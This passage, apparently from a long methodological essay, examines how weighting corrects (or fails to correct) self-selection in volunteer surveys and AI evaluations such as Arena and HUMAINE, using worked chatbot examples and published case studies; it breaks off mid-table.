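One option is to ask the panel a benchmark question whose true population answer is known, and to leave that question out of the weighting. Suppose the company publishes that 12% of its users reported a bad answer last month, but the weighted panel gives 19%. Users who reported one must then have joined the panel at about 1.7 times the rate of other users. *Big data, big problems* (2021) explains that a known population value also lets the analyst calculate Meng's correlation, as Bradley and colleagues did with official vaccination counts in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021). The correlation is specific to the question, however. A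 panel could match the population exactly on tablet ownership and still contain too many failures, so the benchmark should be as close as possible to the outcome being evaluated.

Comparing early and late joiners is a cheaper test. If people who joined only after two reminders resemble those who never joined, a lower failure rate among late joiners suggests that users who experienced failures were more likely to volunteer. The evaluator should compare people with the same level of usage and check that the company didn't update the chatbot between the two waves. Finding no difference doesn't rule out this selection. In the invented panel, if users who experienced a failure are twice as likely to join in every wave, early and late joiners have the same inflated failure rate.

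The most direct check is to score a small random sample. With 200 randomly drawn conversations, one per user, the evaluator would expect 29 failures, or 14.5%, with a standard error of 2.5 points. The difference from the panel's estimate of 24.7% would be statistically significant about 96% of the time. The same sample would detect a bias of three points only about one time in five. Zhang argues that a supplementary sample may be necessary for valid estimates, but that it can be much smaller when a large volunteer sample already exists. Morandi and Viswanathan similarly recommend comparing corrected feedback with a small set of conversations that people have labelled. That set has to be random too, since a set of complaints would have the same bias as the feedback. If many of the 200 users refuse to share their conversations, the check will also be affected by self-selection.

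### How strong the hidden selection must be

When none of these checks is possible, the evaluator can at least calculate how much hidden selection would change the conclusion. Suppose that, among users with the same level of usage, those with a failed conversation are $k$ times as likely to join as the others. Selection then multiplies the odds of failure by $k$. If the odds on the panel are $o$, the true failure rate in that group is

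$$p = \frac{o}{k + o}.$$

For the invented panel that attracts failures, the odds are 0.222 for light users and 0.667 for heavy users. The evaluator applies the formula to each group, then averages the results with weights of 70% for light users and 30% for heavy users.

| How many times as likely failed users are to join ($k$) | Light users | Heavy users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.8% | 57.1% | 38.7% |
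| 1 (ignorable participation) | 18.2% | 40.0% | 24.7% |
| 1.33 | 14.3% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| 2 (the true value) | 10.0% | 25.0% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 6.9% | 18.2% | 10.3% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 6.3% | 3.4% |

The conclusion that the chatbot fails more than 20% of users no longer holds if failed users are a third more likely than other users to join the panel. The conclusion that it fails more than 10% holds until they are about 3.1 times as likely to join. These thresholds leave out sampling error, so an evaluator should repeat the calculation with the lower end of the interval.

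The data can't show which row is right, but other evidence can make some rows more plausible. Heavy users join this panel at 5.4 times the rate of light users, so a further difference of a third due to failures would not be surprising. If failures affect joining as much as complaints did in the benchmark example, $k$ is about 1.7 and the estimate is 16.4%. Values of $k$ close to 1 are easier to defend for a paid panel whose members sign up before the evaluator draws a conversation at random. For a feedback button, the evaluator would have to consider values up to 10, and the estimate could range from 3% to 25%.

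## How well weighting has corrected opt-in surveys and volunteer cohorts

An evaluator who doesn't know how strongly a system's failures affect whether users join the panel can at least look at how far off weighted volunteer samples have been in the past. Researchers have checked such samples against official counts and large government surveys, which give answers close to the truth on questions such as whether someone voted or received food stamps. Weighting usually removed part of the error but left a good deal of it, and on a few questions it made the error larger.

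### Crash victims in trauma centres

Michael Elliott developed the algebra for pseudo-weights shown earlier with car-crash data in mind. The Crash Injury Research Engineering Network (CIREN) keeps detailed medical records on crash victims, nearly all seriously injured, who reached one of eight American trauma centres. People with minor injuries tend to go to smaller hospitals, and the most severely injured die before reaching a hospital, so the records contain too few of both. Medical researchers had nevertheless often used CIREN to study what makes an injury more likely.

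NASS-CDS, a government database, holds a probability sample of crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, but it has less medical detail than CIREN. Elliot proposed using it as the reference sample for the CIREN patients. If NASS-CDS included the injury being studied, an analyst could pool the two sets of records. Otherwise, its crashes could serve as controls for the CIREN cases.

Elliot tested the idea only in the injury simulation described earlier. The 95% intervals from the pooled samples contained the true effect 12% of the time without pseudo-weights and 93% of the time with good ones. However, the simulated analysis used the one variable that drove selection, which real crash records may lack. Elliot also warned that better modelling may not fix errors in the answers themselves, for example when one sample talks to an interviewer and the other fills in a web form.

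### How much error remained

The Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) is one of the broadest tests of weighting on real volunteers. It compared more than 30,000 interviews from three firms' opt-in panels, conducted in the summer of 2016, with 24 benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys, on subjects from voting to food allergies. The unweighted answers were off by 8.4 percentage points on average, even though the firms had filled demographic quotas. Weighting on age, sex, education, race and region reduced the average error to about 7.6 points. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical Christianity reduced it to 6 points at best, about 30% below the unweighted error.

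Google (2019) found a similar reduction of 24% in Pew's samples, but only 10% in its own product, Google Surveys.

Statistics Canada had more success with visitors to its website who had volunteered for online surveys during the pandemic. *Handling non-probability samples through inverse probability weighting* (Beaumont, Bosa and colleagues, 2024) used data from the 31,415 volunteers who answered a questionnaire in June 2020. The reference sample was the country's Labour Force Survey, with data on 87,779 people. The two samples shared eight variables: age, sex, region, education, immigration status, household size, marital status and employment. The researchers could check their results against a separate probability survey that had asked 4,209 people the same questions.

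The table shows the results for a logistic participation model without interactions, fitted by Chen, Li and Wu's method. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| What people reported | Volunteers, unweighted | Volunteers, weighted | Probability survey | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a university degree | 64.5% | 29.7% | 30.6% | 97% |
| Worked during the week in question | 65.4% | 50.2% | 50.1% | 99% |
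| Usually works at a fixed place outside the home | 50.2% | 40.4% | 40.2% | 98% |
| Worked mostly at home that week | 45.6% | 28.0% | 19.3% | 67% |
| Has "more than enough" income | 32.1% | 23.5% | 15.9% | 53% |
| Very concerned about large gatherings | 70.0% | 62.4% | 54.4% | 49% |
| Very likely to get a Covid vaccine | 74.2% | 67.9% | 57.3% | 37% |
| Fears being a target for not always wearing a mask | 9.9% | 11.4% | 9.8% | Gap grew by 1.5 points |
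| Orders as much take-out food as before | 45.6% | 43.5% | 46.2% | Gap grew by 2.1 points |

The first two rows barely test the weighting, because education and employment were among the weighting variables. The third row is better evidence that weighting worked. In the next four rows, the volunteers differed from other Canadians in ways that the eight weighting variables only partly captured, perhaps because people who seek out a government survey about Covid take the disease more seriously. Some of the remaining gap could come from error in the probability survey, which had a response rate of only about 15%.

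Two very large American surveys overestimated Covid vaccination in the spring of 2021, although both used weights. Delphi-Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users. By the end of May, it estimated that 70% of adults had received at least one vaccine dose, when the official figure was 53%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey was 14 percentage points too high. Delphi-Facebook weighted its responses by age, gender and state, and the Census Bureau also used education, race and ethnicity.

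Both surveys invited people at random from incomplete lists, so neither was an opt-in panel, but the people who replied were evidently more likely to be vaccinated than others with the same recorded characteristics. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* presents the result as an example of Meng's identity. A simple random sample of 250,000 would have a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points.

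Volunteering can distort relationships between variables as well as averages. UK Biobank, a medical database on about 500,000 British volunteers, has too many older people, women and people of higher social status. Researchers used census records to build a sample representing everyone the project had invited, and estimated participation probabilities from the demographic variables in both sources. They then checked 21 relationships between pairs of those variables, and some ran in the wrong direction in the unweighted volunteer data.

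Weights built from demographic variables should correct relationships among those variables well, so this test can't show whether they also correct findings about disease. In genetic studies, weighting also reduced precision, cutting the effective sample size by 61% on average, from 337,543 people to 130,684. It produced larger estimates of genetic effects across ten traits, but there is no census of genetic effects to check them against, so it is unclear whether they are closer to the truth.

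### Outcomes that improve and outcomes that get worse

In the Pew experiment, weighting helped most with political engagement. Unweighted estimates on that subject were off by 22.3 points on average. The most elaborate method removed 2.9 points using demographics alone and another 8.8 when it also used the political variables, leaving an error of 10.6. Registered voters were overrepresented among the volunteers by 19 points, and registration strongly predicts voting. The weighted samples still overstated turnout in the 2014 midterm election by 17 points, down from 32. Mercer and colleagues suspect that some people claimed to have voted when they hadn't, which weighting on registration would not correct.

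Weighting barely changed the estimates for family life and personal characteristics, and it made those for personal finances worse. The volunteers were poorer than the public. Households with incomes of $100,000 or more were underrepresented by about 8 percentage points, and households that had received food stamps were overrepresented by 13. But people with postgraduate degrees were also overrepresented, by 6 points. Weighting reduced the influence of highly educated people, who tend to have more money, which made the sample even poorer. Weighting on the political variables added to the problem because registered voters also tend to be better off.

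The Canadian volunteers were more educated and more financially comfortable than the population, so weighting on education moved the income estimate in the right direction. Weighting on the same variable can therefore reduce the error in one panel and increase it in another, depending on how else the volunteers differ from the population.

The invented chatbot could have the same problem. Suppose that its panel attracts people who are good at writing prompts, so that the chatbot fails only 6% of the light users and 18% of the heavy users on the panel. If 70% of the panel are heavy users, the raw failure rate is 14.4%, which is almost exactly right because the surplus of heavy users raises the rate about as much as the panel's extra skill lowers it. Weighting on usage corrects only the surplus of heavy users, so the panel is perfectly balanced on usage but the estimate falls to 9.6%, five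 points too low.

### People who answer yes to everything

*Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) notes that methods for making opt-in samples more representative assume that volunteers tell the truth, but that commercial samples contain a significant amount of false information.

The evidence comes largely from a second Pew study, *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (Mercer and Lau, 2023). The researchers gave the same questionnaire to three opt-in samples and three panels recruited from random addresses, with about 5,000 adults in each. They weighted all six in the same way, on demographics, volunteering, voter registration, party, religion and internet use, and compared the results with 28 benchmarks. The average error was 5.8 points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the random panels, although no more than 7% of the people originally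 approached for the random panels took the survey. The study doesn't report errors before weighting, so we can't tell from it how much the weights helped.

Some of the weighted opt-in estimates were far off, overstating the share of adults who had received food stamps by 16 points, Social Security by 15 and workers' compensation by 9. Only 0.1% of American adults had received at least three of the four benefits the survey covered, but 6% to 9% of each opt-in sample said they had. An average of 8% of opt-in respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, compared with about 1% on the random panels. Mercer and Lau conclude that many people were clicking "yes" regardless of the question, possibly because a "no" often ends a paid survey early.

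If 8% of a sample answers yes to every question, the estimate for any rare experience rises by nearly 8 points. That would account for most of the error on workers' compensation and about half of it on food stamps. Some of the apparent poverty in the 2016 samples may have had the same cause.

Weighting is a poor remedy for false answers because they also affect the weighting variables. People who answered yes to at least 10 questions made up 15% of those who said they were under 30 and 19% of those who said they were Hispanic, but well under 1% of those aged 65 and over. One possible reason for the age difference is that the menu for year of birth started with the most recent years, so claiming to be young took less scrolling. If a panel has too few real Hispanic members, weighting on ethnicity also gives more influence to people who falsely claim to be Hispanic. Routine quality checks had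 already removed 259 people, less than 2% of the three samples.

False answers can produce alarming headlines about small groups. In December 2023, *The Economist* and YouGov reported a striking amount of Holocaust denial among Americans aged 18 to 29 in an opt-in poll. A Pew survey of a randomly recruited panel the following March did not reproduce the result, according to Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*.

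The damage to an AI evaluation depends on who decides whether a conversation failed. If the evaluator of the invented chatbot asked panel members whether their conversations had failed, and 8% of each group said yes regardless of the truth, the weighted failure rate would rise from 14.5% to 21.3%. Scoring the conversations directly would avoid this error, but the evaluator would still rely on members to report how much they use the chatbot.

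### Whether variables matter more than estimators

Mercer and colleagues also used the 2016 samples to compare the benefit of better variables with that of better methods, trying seven methods in all. The simplest was raking, which adjusts the weights for one variable after another until the sample matches the population on all of them. Others used a machine-learning model to estimate participation probabilities, or matched each member of a population file to the most similar volunteer and discarded the unmatched volunteers. Some combined several of these steps.

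Adding the political variables reduced the average error by 1.4 points. No method using the same variables beat raking by more than 0.3 points. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 people left raking's average error at 6.3 points.

*The most important aspect of a statistical analysis is not what you do* (2018), a reply to the Pew study, argues that this contrast is partly misleading, because complex methods can let an analyst adjust for more variables. Its main example is multilevel regression and poststratification, which predicts the outcome for many small groups, using data from similar groups to inform each prediction, and then averages the predictions weighted by each group's share of the population. Pew left this method out because it needs a separate model for every question, which is a drawback for a general opinion survey but not for an evaluator estimating a single failure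 rate.

A simulation by Kawano and colleagues supports Pew's conclusion when every method has the same variables. They took 1.48 million people in California from a census survey as their population and estimated public health coverage in each of 281 areas. In each of 100 runs, they drew about 74,000 volunteers and a random sample of about 7,300. Income affected who volunteered, but the weights used only age, race and sex. The researchers set the raw error at about 3, 6 or 19 points to match the favourable, typical and extreme errors in Pew's 2023 study. Changing the participation model made almost no difference at any of these error levels.

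Weights that used no reference sample, only the volunteers and population counts by age, race, sex and area, did nearly as well. The test is demanding because this coverage depends on income, which the analyst was not allowed to use.

In the Canadian data, the choice of weighting method mattered when the reference sample was small. With the Labour Force Survey as the reference sample, all seven methods gave similar results. When Beaumont and colleagues replaced it with the much smaller probability survey of 4,209 people, the estimated share with a university degree ranged from 21% to 44% across the methods, compared with 31% in the survey itself.

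The worst results came from a logistic model that selected interactions automatically. Its estimate of the share who were very likely to get vaccinated was 78%, further from the survey's 57% than the unweighted estimate of 74%. Its weights were so uneven that the effective sample size formula gives about 20 people out of 31,415.

Sorting people into groups with similar estimated probabilities, and giving everyone in a group the same weight, prevented the most extreme weights. A simple logistic model with 20 such groups had an effective sample size of about 7,400 and estimated the share with a degree at 34%. Classification trees gave an even closer estimate of 31%. With a small reference sample, an unstable model can add more error than the right variables remove, so the choice of variables matters more once the sample is large enough to support the model.

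### Where opt-in samples do well

Opt-in surveys are best known for their success in election polling. According to *The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples*, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research concluded in 2013 that opt-in samples had often performed well in electoral polling, with less clear evidence elsewhere. In Pew's 2023 study, all three opt-in samples accurately measured how people had voted in 2020. On turnout, two came within a percentage point of the official figure and the third was 3 points too high, while the random panels overstated it by 8 or 9 points. People who stay on a random panel for years seem to be unusually civic-minded, and weighting on volunteering and voter registration hadn't fully corrected for that. The opt-in samples were also nearly as accurate as the random panels for people aged 65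 and over, with an average error of 2.6 points on the 25 questions that had a benchmark for that group.

Survey firms say that some opt-in panels are much better than others. In a 2016 Pew comparison of nine opt-in samples, the most accurate one was weighted on variables beyond basic demographics, including voter registration and internet use. YouGov's *Pew Research* cites that comparison as evidence that the firm outperforms its competitors.

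Another firm, Verasight, put Pew's 2023 questions to its own panel. Enns, Goranson and colleagues report that this panel was more accurate than all three of Pew's opt-in samples. This is weaker evidence than a comparison by an outside group, because Verasight tested its own panel after the questions and benchmarks were public. But Pew's opt-in samples did differ in accuracy, with average errors from 5.0 to 6.4 points.

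Volunteers can also add information about groups that a random sample barely covers. In Kawano and colleagues' simulation, the random sample had only about 26 people per area, compared with roughly 260 volunteers. The table shows the typical error for a single area in percentage points, calculated from the paper's mean squared errors.

| Method | Favourable (raw error 3 points) | Typical (6 points) | Extreme (19 points) |
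|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample alone | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Random sample with a regression model | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Both samples, volunteers weighted on age, race and sex | 4.0 | 5.9 | 17.5 |
| The same, with the outcome in the participation model | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Regression model that trusts volunteers only if they agree with the random sample | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

With a favourable panel, adding weighted volunteers reduced the error even compared with a good model of the random sample. With a typical panel, adding them gave no such advantage, and with an extreme one it made the estimates far worse. The 95% intervals from ordinary weighting contained the true value 85% of the time with the favourable panel, 61% with the typical one and 3% with the extreme one.

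The method in the fourth row requires a random sample that records the outcome as well as the background variables. The analyst can then estimate how the outcome itself affects volunteering, instead of assuming it has no effect. Estimating that effect raised interval coverage to 94%, 93% and 79%.

The method in the last row also needs the outcome in both samples. It compares how the outcome depends on age, race and sex among the volunteers and in the random sample, and gives the volunteers less influence the more the two relationships differ. With the extreme panel, it did no worse than the random sample with a regression model. This helps because analysts rarely know in advance how biased a panel is. With a typical panel, however, its intervals were too narrow and contained the true value only 80% of the time.

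## How AI evaluations have adjusted for who took part

Even the AI evaluations closest to the full reference-sample method do not apply all of it to a deployed system. The study of ChatGPT's health advice describes only its own donors, Guerdan and colleagues corrected for selection they created themselves, and Morandi and Viswanathan tested their correction for feedback buttons on simulated clicks. Two other projects weight real volunteers' answers. One ranks AI models and weights its voters to match the general population. The other asks scientists to rate AI-generated ideas and weights those who replied to match everyone on the contact list.

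### A ranking weighted to the census

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 language models based on the votes of 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. All three work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and sells access to them. The paper criticises Chatbot Arena for its self-selected voters, but Prolific's members also chose to join.

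Each participant picked a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models side by side. After at least three exchanges, the participant compared the models on four qualities and overall, with ties allowed. The task took about 15 minutes and paid £9 an hour. In each country, the researchers recruited from three age bands and four ethnic groups, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK, for a total of 22 groups. People who belonged to several groups could take part once for each.

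HUMAINE uses a Bradley-Terry model with two additions. One allows for ties, and the other lets groups of voters disagree. When a voter compares models $i$ and $j$, the advantage of model $i$ is

$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(\Delta u_i - \Delta u_j),$$

where $\theta$ is a model's general skill and $\Delta u$ is the sum of its adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. The chances of a win, a tie and a loss are in the ratio $e^{\eta} : \nu : e^{-\eta}$, where $\nu$ reflects how often people declare ties. The model is hierarchical, meaning that it estimates all groups together and keeps a group's adjustments small unless the votes support larger ones.

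The researchers then average the adjustments over the population:

$$\theta_i^{\text{pop}} = \theta_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\sum_g w_g\,u_{i,g}$$

Here $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population within its category (age, ethnicity or politics). This is post-stratification with an outcome model, so it needs no participation probabilities. Because the three categories enter separately, the model can't represent a preference found only among, say, young conservatives. Petrova and colleagues describe all the shares as census data, but neither country's census asks about politics, so the political shares must come from another source.

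Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth. Some of this variation is probably noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the groups were of broadly similar size, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why ranks varied most by age.

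The votes contain little information about safety. On "Trust, Ethics & Safety", 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, and the researchers suspect that open-ended conversations seldom raise the issue. They also accessed the models through a developer service with default settings, so the ranking does not cover the instructions, tools and memory of the consumer apps.

HUMAINE has no reference sample of AI users, and its weights don't account for how much people use AI. The researchers acknowledge that they left out gender, education and socioeconomic status. The choice of population can change which model wins. In an invented example, two models have the same general skill. The first has adjustments of +0.6 for the youngest age band, 0 for the middle band and −0.6 for the oldest, while all ages like the second equally. If the bands make up 30%, 33% and 37% of adults, the second model wins 51%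 of the votes that aren't ties. If they make up 45%, 35% and 20% of AI users, the first model wins 54%.

Prolific's members also seem to use AI much more than the public does. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), 63% of the 500 members surveyed said they used ChatGPT at least once a week. In Pew's survey, about 34% of American adults used any chatbot several times a week or more. The questions differ, and the Prolific sample was mostly British, but the gap is large. If regular users prefer different models from occasional users of the same age, ethnicity and politics, HUMAINE's ranking is wrong for the general population too.

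Other analysts can at least replace the census shares with their own, because the dataset includes each voter's age, country, ethnicity and politics. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that the dataset had grown to 174,000 votes on 33 models by early 2026.

### Arena's anonymous voters

Far less is known about the voters on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. A public log of 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024 identifies voters only by a scrambled code derived from their network address. It records the language and difficulty of each prompt but not the voter's age, job or experience with AI. The Arena data used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) do not identify voters at all, so its analysis treats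 every vote as coming from a different user.

Arena does use inverse-probability weights, but they correct for which models people see. The site shows some pairs of models more often than others, partly to collect more votes on close contests. To compensate, Chiang and colleagues choose the scores that maximise

$$\sum_{\text{votes}} \frac{1}{P(\text{pair})}\,\log P(\text{winner beats loser}),$$

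where $P(\text{pair})$ is the probability that Arena shows that pair. These are true design weights, because Arena draws the pairs itself and knows the probabilities. It has no such knowledge of who visits the site, and the formula contains nothing about the voter.

The researchers also had experts judge a sample of the same contests. The experts agreed with the voters 72% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90%. This is good evidence that voters judge answers sensibly, but it doesn't show that the prompts resemble ordinary use, because the experts saw only prompts written by Arena's visitors.

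A few people cast a disproportionate share of the votes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million of the logged votes and found that the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of them. These voters each cast more than 50 votes, compared with two or three for everyone else. An Arena score is therefore closer to an average over votes than an average over people. Analysts could use the scrambled codes to partly correct for this, although people in an office may share one address and one person may use several.

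In the same study, Chen and colleagues found a change in voters' standards that no weighting of people could correct. They tracked votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Among new and returning voters together, the share of "both are bad" votes for a given pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. When they compared each returning voter only with that person's earlier votes, the increase was 1.9 points. Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts barely changed the result. In 2024, however, the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of decisive votes.

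In any panel whose members judge for themselves whether a conversation failed, the measured failure rate of an unchanged chatbot could rise from last year to this year, even with perfect weights. The researchers measured this drift on other unchanged models in the same months and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend from 1.4 points a month to 0.2.

### Private tests and a fragile first place

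Selection can also affect which models' scores become public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, picking the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points, enough to raise a model's win rate against an equally rated model from 50% to 64%.

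LMArena, which operates Arena, disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and said the real effect was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and would shrink as new votes arrived. It also said that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed. But it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

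The gain from choosing the best of ten versions depends on why their scores differ. The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points implies a standard deviation of 65 points. LMArena quotes a margin of error of 27 points for one of the models in the critics' experiment, which implies a standard deviation of about 14 points. With that standard deviation, luck alone would add about 21 points. A much larger gain would require versions that really differ in quality, and much of the chosen version's higher score would then reflect its better quality.

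In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) removed the votes with the most influence on the ranking and recalculated the scores. They found that dropping 0.003% of the votes, about two in a historical dataset of some 50,000, was enough to change the top-ranked model. The rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert judges and carefully written prompts, were notably more robust.

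This is a worst case, because the method searches for the most damaging votes. It mostly shows that the leading models were almost tied, and it doesn't show that the votes were biased. But weighting by type of voter would change the influence of thousands of votes, often severalfold, which could easily change which model ranks first when that depends on two votes. Giving each model a single score is also a problem, since *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) cites evidence that Arena's votes don't fit that assumption.

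### Scientists and a complete contact list

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had information on everyone who didn't take part, which most evaluators lack. They invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to rate research ideas that 26 language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Usable ratings came from 6,749 scientists, about one for every 18 preprints, who judged the ideas' novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and their own willingness to adopt them.

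For each person on the contact list, the researchers knew the field, publication rate, citation rate, years in research and the share of earlier papers that involved AI. They therefore needed no reference sample. They fitted a logistic regression for the probability of responding, separately in each field, with squares and interactions of the variables. Each respondent's weight was

$$w_i = \frac{\Pr(S=1)}{\hat p(X_i)},$$

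where $\Pr(S=1)$ is the overall response rate and $\hat p(X_i)$ is the estimated rate for scientists with the same characteristics. They limited the estimated rates to between 2% and 98% and capped the largest 1% of the weights. If the overall rate was about 5.5%, the lower limit alone would keep any weight from exceeding 2.8, so the weights could correct only partly for the kinds of scientist who almost never reply.

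Bao and colleagues used the weights to check their regression results, such as the finding that scientists prefer ideas similar to their own. The coefficients barely changed, which supports those relationships. However, this check does not provide a weighted estimate of how scientists in general would rate the ideas. If people with strong views on AI were more likely to reply, the average ratings could be wrong even if the relationships stayed the same.

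The researchers also report that respondents matched the full set of preprints across 117 subtopics, with a correlation of 0.98. There can still be noticeable gaps at that correlation, because large subtopics are large in both groups. Cardiovascular medicine, for example, accounted for 11.4% of the medical preprints but 7.8% of the medical respondents. The list also doesn't record how scientists felt about AI before being invited, which seems the most likely source of hidden selection.

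### A weighting test with a known answer

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, October 2026) shows how much inverse-probability weights can miss even when they look unremarkable. The study sampled test items, not people, but the statistical problem is the same. Pan and Pan tested whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning steps it is supposed to follow. They gave models arithmetic problems, replaced one intermediate value, and checked whether the new answer was right for the altered problem, which they called "compliance".

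Some evaluations of reasoning count only the problems that the model solved correctly in the first place. Pan and Pan could calculate the right answer to every altered problem, so they could measure compliance with and without this restriction. The model GLM-5.3 complied on 50.7% of all 1,000 problems, but on 58.1% of the 515 that it had first solved correctly. The gap is exactly

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,C)}{P(C=1)} = \frac{0.0379}{0.515} = 7.4\text{ points},$$

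where $A$ is 1 if the model complied and $C$ is 1 if its original answer was correct.

Here, a correct first answer is analogous to joining a panel. The only shared variable is the number of steps the researchers could edit, which roughly measures difficulty.

| Editable steps | Problems | Compliance, all problems | Compliance, correctly solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 92.2% | 94.2% |
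| 2 | 104 | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| 3 | 232 | 37.9% | 40.8% |
| 5 | 223 | 42.6% | 49.6% |
| 7 | 100 | 32.0% | 40.5% |
| 8 | 123 | 41.5% | 50.0% |
| 11 | 103 | 55.3% | 61.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 50.7% | 58.1% |

Weights from a logistic regression on the number of steps lowered the selected estimate to 56.4%, which removed 23% of the gap. Weights calculated separately for each number of steps lowered it to 55.5%, which removed 34%. The second set of weights restored the mix of short and long problems, but within most rows of the table, correctly solved problems still had higher compliance. Participation was therefore not ignorable given the number of steps, and a better model of that variable could not have fixed this.

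The largest logistic weight was 3.8, and the effective sample size was 472 out of 515. An evaluator with only the correctly solved problems would therefore have had little reason to suspect that most of the bias remained.

The test is somewhat harsh, because a real evaluator would normally have more than one variable. The researchers also counted missing answers as failures to comply, which widened the gap. The gaps for three other models were smaller, at 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and the first two could be due to chance.

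### Panel members who ask a chatbot

Weighting can't help if panel members don't give their own answers. The political scientist Sean Westwood has warned that AI threatens online surveys, and in 2026 he and a co-author argued that AI contamination is "real and substantial". David Rothschild and colleagues published a reply questioning the evidence. Sehgal and colleagues explain that the question was hard to settle partly because published estimates of AI help ranged from 0% to 35%. These estimates came mostly from single studies and relied on what people admitted or on unreliable detection software.

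Sehgal's team observed the behaviour more directly. They had ChatGPT histories donated by Prolific members for an unrelated study, and they asked the same people for their records of Prolific tasks. By matching the times, they could see what 408 weekly ChatGPT users had asked the chatbot during 712,930 task submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. They then used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer, and its labels matched a human reader's on 88 of 100 sampled submissions.

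ChatGPT had helped with 1.0% of the submissions. About 68% of the members had used it at least once, but 5% of them, or 21 people, made 64% of the assisted submissions. Over half of the assisted submissions included AI-written content for a subjective answer, such as an opinion, preference or evaluation, which many AI evaluations ask for. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 for which the instructions clearly forbade AI.

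These members became donors in two stages. Of 2,884 eligible people, 767 completed the first study and donated their chats, and 425 of those later shared their task records. The 425 had used ChatGPT about as much as the 342 who didn't share (a median of 0.252 conversations a day, against 0.259), and the demographic differences were small. The evidence on selection doesn't cover the 2,117 people lost at the first stage, some of whom may have had chats full of survey questions that they preferred not to show a researcher.

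The 1% could therefore be too low. It also excludes help from other chatbots, which 76.5% of the donors used more than once a month. But the donors all used ChatGPT at least weekly, so they probably relied on it more than the average Prolific member. Sehgal and colleagues don't claim to know which error is larger.

Their result weakens the case for alarm but does not settle the dispute. Westwood and a co-author had projected that AI help in 4.4% of responses would inflate one result by 2.3 percentage points. If the effect is proportional, help in 1% would inflate it by about half a point. But the 1% is an average over more than 127,000 studies, and help was more common in longer and better-paid tasks. An evaluation that asks people to hold a long conversation and then write about it could have a higher rate.

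An evaluator can reduce the number of AI-assisted submissions by checking members' records across many studies. Without the 21 members who submitted them most often, the rate would have been 0.4%. Checking only written answers would miss many of these submissions, because about half involved ratings, multiple-choice questions or other restricted answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text doesn't cover.

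Weighting can raise or lower the influence of a few members who let another chatbot answer for them. Suppose the members of the invented panel judge their own conversations, and 20 of the 2,000 hand the task to another chatbot. Those 20 carry 0.4% of the total weight if they are all heavy users and 2.3% if they are all light users. The donors who used ChatGPT most were also the most likely to get help from it, so the assisted answers on such a panel would probably tend to have smaller weights.

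## Choosing between weighting and a random sample

Weighting usually leaves some bias, and recruiting more volunteers doesn't reduce it. A random sample has no selection bias if nobody refuses and no group is missing, but it may be small, and outsiders often can't draw one. The mean squared error puts the two designs on one scale:

$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. A random sample of $n$ conversations, one per user, has no bias, so at the invented chatbot's true failure rate of 14.5% its typical error is $\sqrt{0.145 \times 0.855/n}$. That is 3 percentage points when $n$ is about 138. A weighted panel with 3 points of remaining bias is therefore no more accurate than about 138 random conversations, however many people volunteer.

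| Bias left after weighting (invented panel) | Equally accurate random sample, 2,000 volunteers | Equally accurate random sample, unlimited volunteers |
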